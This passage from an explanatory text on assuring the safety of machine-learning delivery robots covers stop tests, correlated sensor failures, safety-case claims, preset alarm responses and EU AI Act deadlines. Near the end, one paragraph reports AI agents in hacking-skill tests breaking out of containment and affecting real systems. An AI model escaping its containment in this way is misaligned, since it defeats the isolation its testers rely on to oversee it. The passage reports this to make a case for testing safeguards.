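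The company should test all these measures without help from the detector. Engineers can force the detector to report "nobody" and drive a robot at a dummy. By the zero-failure formula, 2,995 approaches without a collision would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the independent stop fails less than once in 1,000 times. At one approach a minute, the test takes about 50 hours, and the company should run all of it once on dry ground and once on wet. Engineers should also cover the camera, cut off the positioning signal while a robot is on a ramp, and disconnect the mobile network to see whether the fallback still works.

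The stopping test results remain valid when the company retrains the detector, because the test did not use the detector. This is a large practical advantage over tests of the detector itself.

### How much a second sensor adds

Suppose the scanner turns out to overlook one pedestrian in 1,000. The detector misses 27 people a day. If the scanner's failures have nothing to do with the detector's, both will fail for the same person

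27 × 0.001 = 0.027 times a day

or about once in 37 days.

However, the conditions that make the detector miss people can also make the scanner fail. Heavy rain blurs the camera's image and scatters the scanner's light, and one splash from a puddle can cover both sensors with mud. Suppose the scanner fails for 10% of the people whom the detector misses on rainy nights. The detector misses ten people a day in those conditions, so both would miss the same person about once a day.

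The scanner can have the same overall failure rate, about 0.1%, in both cases, and also in a third one:

| How the scanner fails | Share of rainy-night misses for which it also fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often in all weather, independently of the detector | 0.1% | Once in 37 days |
| More often on rainy nights, but otherwise independently | 1.6% | Once in 6 days |
| Often for the same people as the detector on rainy nights | 10% | About once a day |

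In the middle row, no dirt or splash affects both the scanner and the detector. They fail together more often only because both do worse on rainy nights.

The exact formula is

P(both fail) = P(detector misses) × P(scanner fails, given that the detector has missed)

Multiplying the two sensors' separately measured failure rates replaces the last factor with the scanner's failure rate for all pedestrians. In the bottom row, that rate is 0.1%, but the scanner fails for almost 4% of the people whom the detector misses. Joint failures are therefore nearly 40 times as common as they would be if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. The correlation between them is only about 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always coincide. Pan and colleagues report that AI agents running on the same model also tend to fail together, so multiplying their reliabilities gives the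 wrong answer.

To find the right factor, the company has to check what the scanner recorded when the detector missed a real person. It can't find the factor by testing a clean robot on a track. A month's random audit finds about 30 misses on rainy nights. If the scanner picked up all 30 people, the company could rule out a scanner failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence, since 0.9³⁰ is about 4%. Ruling out 1% would take 299 misses in which the scanner picked up every person, or about ten months of audits.

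Even in the worst of the three cases, the scanner leaves about one person a day undetected instead of 27, so it is well worth having. But putting "once in 37 days" in the safety case would be a mistake.

### What the miss rate can support in a safety case

The company's safety case has one main claim, that the robots are acceptably safe on the listed pavements at the listed speeds. Below it are claims about each hazard, with the evidence for each:

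| Claim | Evidence | Role of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can stop within the scanner's range | Brake tests on dry and wet ground | None |
| The independent stop works | Approaches to a dummy with the detector forced to report "nobody" | None |
| The scanner seldom fails for people whom the detector misses | Scanner records for misses found in the audit | Shows how many such people there are |
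| Serious injuries from collisions stay within the goal | A calculation, checked against recorded contacts | One of several inputs |
| Robots don't block ramps | Route tests, stopping records, reports from wheelchair users | None |
| The list of hazards is adequate | Analysis of the control structure, reviews of incidents | None |

The miss rate is useful for estimating how often the robots will need the independent stop, and for finding the conditions in which they need it most. It can't show that the sensors fail independently or that the list of hazards is complete.

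When a calculation does use the miss rate, the company should check how wrong the rate could be without changing the conclusion. Under the previous section's assumptions about collisions and injuries, one joint failure a day would lead to one serious injury about every 13 years, and the goal was at most one every two years. The robots would therefore still meet the goal if the true miss rate were six times the estimate.

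The umbrellas would use up this seemingly comfortable margin. In the autumn mix they raised the number of misses to 177 a day, 160 of them on rainy nights. If the scanner failed for 10% of those 160 people, both sensors would fail together 16 times a day, and the robots would cause more than one serious injury a year. Multiplying the separate spring failure rates would have predicted one in about 500 years. The safety case therefore also has to include the lower speed in the wet and a rule that keeps the robots indoors on rainy nights.

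AMLAS, the method for building safety arguments mentioned earlier, separates these claims similarly. According to *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), engineers first work out how the learned component could contribute to the system's hazards. They use this to derive safety requirements for the component, and then set requirements for the model. The component's requirements may be less strict if a part without machine learning provides a backup, as the scanner does.

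The main claim in an AMLAS argument is that the component meets the safety requirements engineers have given it. The argument assumes those requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. The company could therefore complete a sound AMLAS argument for its detector while the robots were still blocking ramps.

### Deciding in advance what each alarm will trigger

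An alarm prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. In the autumn with the umbrellas, each day of discussion would mean another 160 missed people on rainy nights. The company should therefore agree on its responses before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the robots running. Its rules might be:

| Signal | Response | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The independent stop fails its self-test | That robot goes to its fallback and stays there | Nobody, because it is automatic | Immediately |
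| A robot seriously injures someone | All robots go to their fallback | Safety engineer on duty | 15 minutes |
| The rainy-night test reaches its threshold of 60 | The design domain no longer includes rainy nights | Safety engineer on duty | Before the next rainy night |
| The overall test reaches its threshold of 20 after an update, and the old version misses fewer people on recent clips | The fleet returns to the old version | Head of engineering | One day |
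| Inputs have changed, with no sign of more misses | Auditors check 300 extra clips from the conditions that have become more common | Head of the audit team | Two days |

Restricting the domain works when failures are concentrated in conditions the robots can recognise. Taking rainy nights out of the autumn mix would remove 160 of the 177 daily misses and a fifth of the encounters. The miss rate for the remaining encounters would be 17 in 16,000, or about 0.11%, within the 0.2% limit.

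Returning to an old version, known as a rollback, helps only if the update caused the problem. It would help if version 13 had made the detector worse on dry days, but not with the umbrellas, because version 12 wasn't trained on them either. The old version must also work with the current camera software, so the company should rehearse a rollback before it needs one. If the overall alarm goes off and neither remedy fits, the fleet can drop to 1 metre per second everywhere while the auditors look for the cause.

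People also need the power to apply the rules. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. The engineer on duty should be able to suspend rainy-night deliveries without asking the sales manager. Lifting a restriction should be harder than imposing one, and should require a new audit under the affected conditions.

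### What to test again after an update

The safety case also has to include a list of changes that cancel parts of the evidence. Pan and colleagues call these refresh triggers. For the robots, the list might start like this:

- *A retrained detector.* Besides testing the detector again, the company has to check the scanner's records for the people whom the new version misses. The two versions may miss different people, so the figure of 10% may no longer hold. The brake tests remain valid.
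- *A higher top speed.* The scanner's range may be too short for the longer stopping distances, and collisions become more severe. Hardly any of the old evidence about collisions remains valid.
- *A new mounting for the scanner.* The company has to repeat the stopping tests and the comparison with the detector's misses, but not the tests of the detector alone.
- *A new district.* The robots need a new map of ramps and of places where they can wait. The mix of encounters will also be different.

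The company can keep these lists short by separating the parts. If the independent stop shared a computer with the detector, an update to either could affect both, and the engineers would have to repeat all the tests.

### When there is no safe way to stop

Some systems have no equivalent of waiting by the wall. An aircraft that loses its runway detector on the approach can't stop in the air. Its pilots can abandon the landing and fly round again, but this requires fuel, working engines and somewhere to land. A sepsis model that withholds a doubtful score doesn't make the patient safer. The fallback is for nurses and doctors to check the patient themselves, which fails if they have stopped doing so because the model usually gives a warning. Hawkins and colleagues list this kind of over-reliance among the issues to consider when a person is the backup.

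Needless stops can also cause harm. The runtime monitor in the earlier example caused about 2,000 of them a day. If robots spend 0.2% of their driving time on ramps and crossings, about four of those stops a day will happen there, or nearly 1,500 a year. The company could have the monitor only slow robots down in such places and let only the scanner stop them. Robots would then block fewer ramps, but a person whom both sensors fail to detect would have less protection.

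Every fallback depends on assumptions about the surroundings. Moving to the side of the pavement assumes that there is space, which there may not be on a market day. Calling an operator assumes that the network works and that somebody is free. If a storm sends 60 robots to their fallback at once, and each takes an operator ten minutes to bring home, three operators will need more than three hours. A company that planned for one stranded robot at a time would have wrongly assumed that failures are independent, as did the engineer who multiplied the failure rates.

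Fallbacks for AI agents have failed because an assumption behind them was false. Pan and colleagues describe tests of hacking skills in which agents affected real systems after breaking out of their containment or using an open route to the network. Some of the usual safeguards had been turned off or reduced for the tests. The testers were relying on isolation, so they needed to test it too.

### What the standards and EU law require

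Most of the standards covering this work come from the car industry. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken brake controller. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) attributes these hazards to gaps in the specification, performance limits and foreseeable misuse. The blocked ramp, the missed umbrella and the teenagers who jump out at robots would be examples, although ISO 21448 is for road vehicles and doesn't apply to the company.

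ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Rainy nights | An adult crossing on a dry day |
| Unknown | A costume that the detector misses | A new kind of hat that it handles well |

The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous situations. Engineers can measure the known ones but can at best estimate the unknown ones indirectly, for example with the Good–Turing estimate. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, adds guidance on the AI components of road vehicles.

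UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, focuses on the safety case. According to the National Academies, which cite the third edition (2023), it requires evidence and reasoning for each safety claim. It therefore covers more than AMLAS, which addresses only the learned component, and mainly models that engineers train on labelled data before release. A company could use AMLAS to write the part of a UL 4600 safety case that concerns its detector.

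The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for risk, accuracy and monitoring for high-risk AI systems. Article 9 requires the provider to manage the system's risks. According to Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, the provider must judge that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the total remaining risk are acceptable. Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* lists it separately from risk management, so a good accuracy figure doesn't meet the duty under Article 9. Article 72 requires a plan for monitoring the system after release.

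The dates have recently changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed many of the duties:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 9 and 15, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 15, for AI in products already under EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
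| Article 72 | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |

The postponement covers the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Although it doesn't mention Article 72, that article probably has little practical effect until those rules apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template.

The same regulation moved machinery out of the main high-risk rules. If the delivery company's robots count as machinery, the duties in all three articles will apply to them only through additions to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must adopt these additions so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

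The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component to a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. The detector clearly fits this definition. The route-planning software may not, if its purpose is quick delivery and it leads robots to block ramps while working as designed. Whether the law covers that hazard could then depend on whether regulators treat the whole robot as the AI system.
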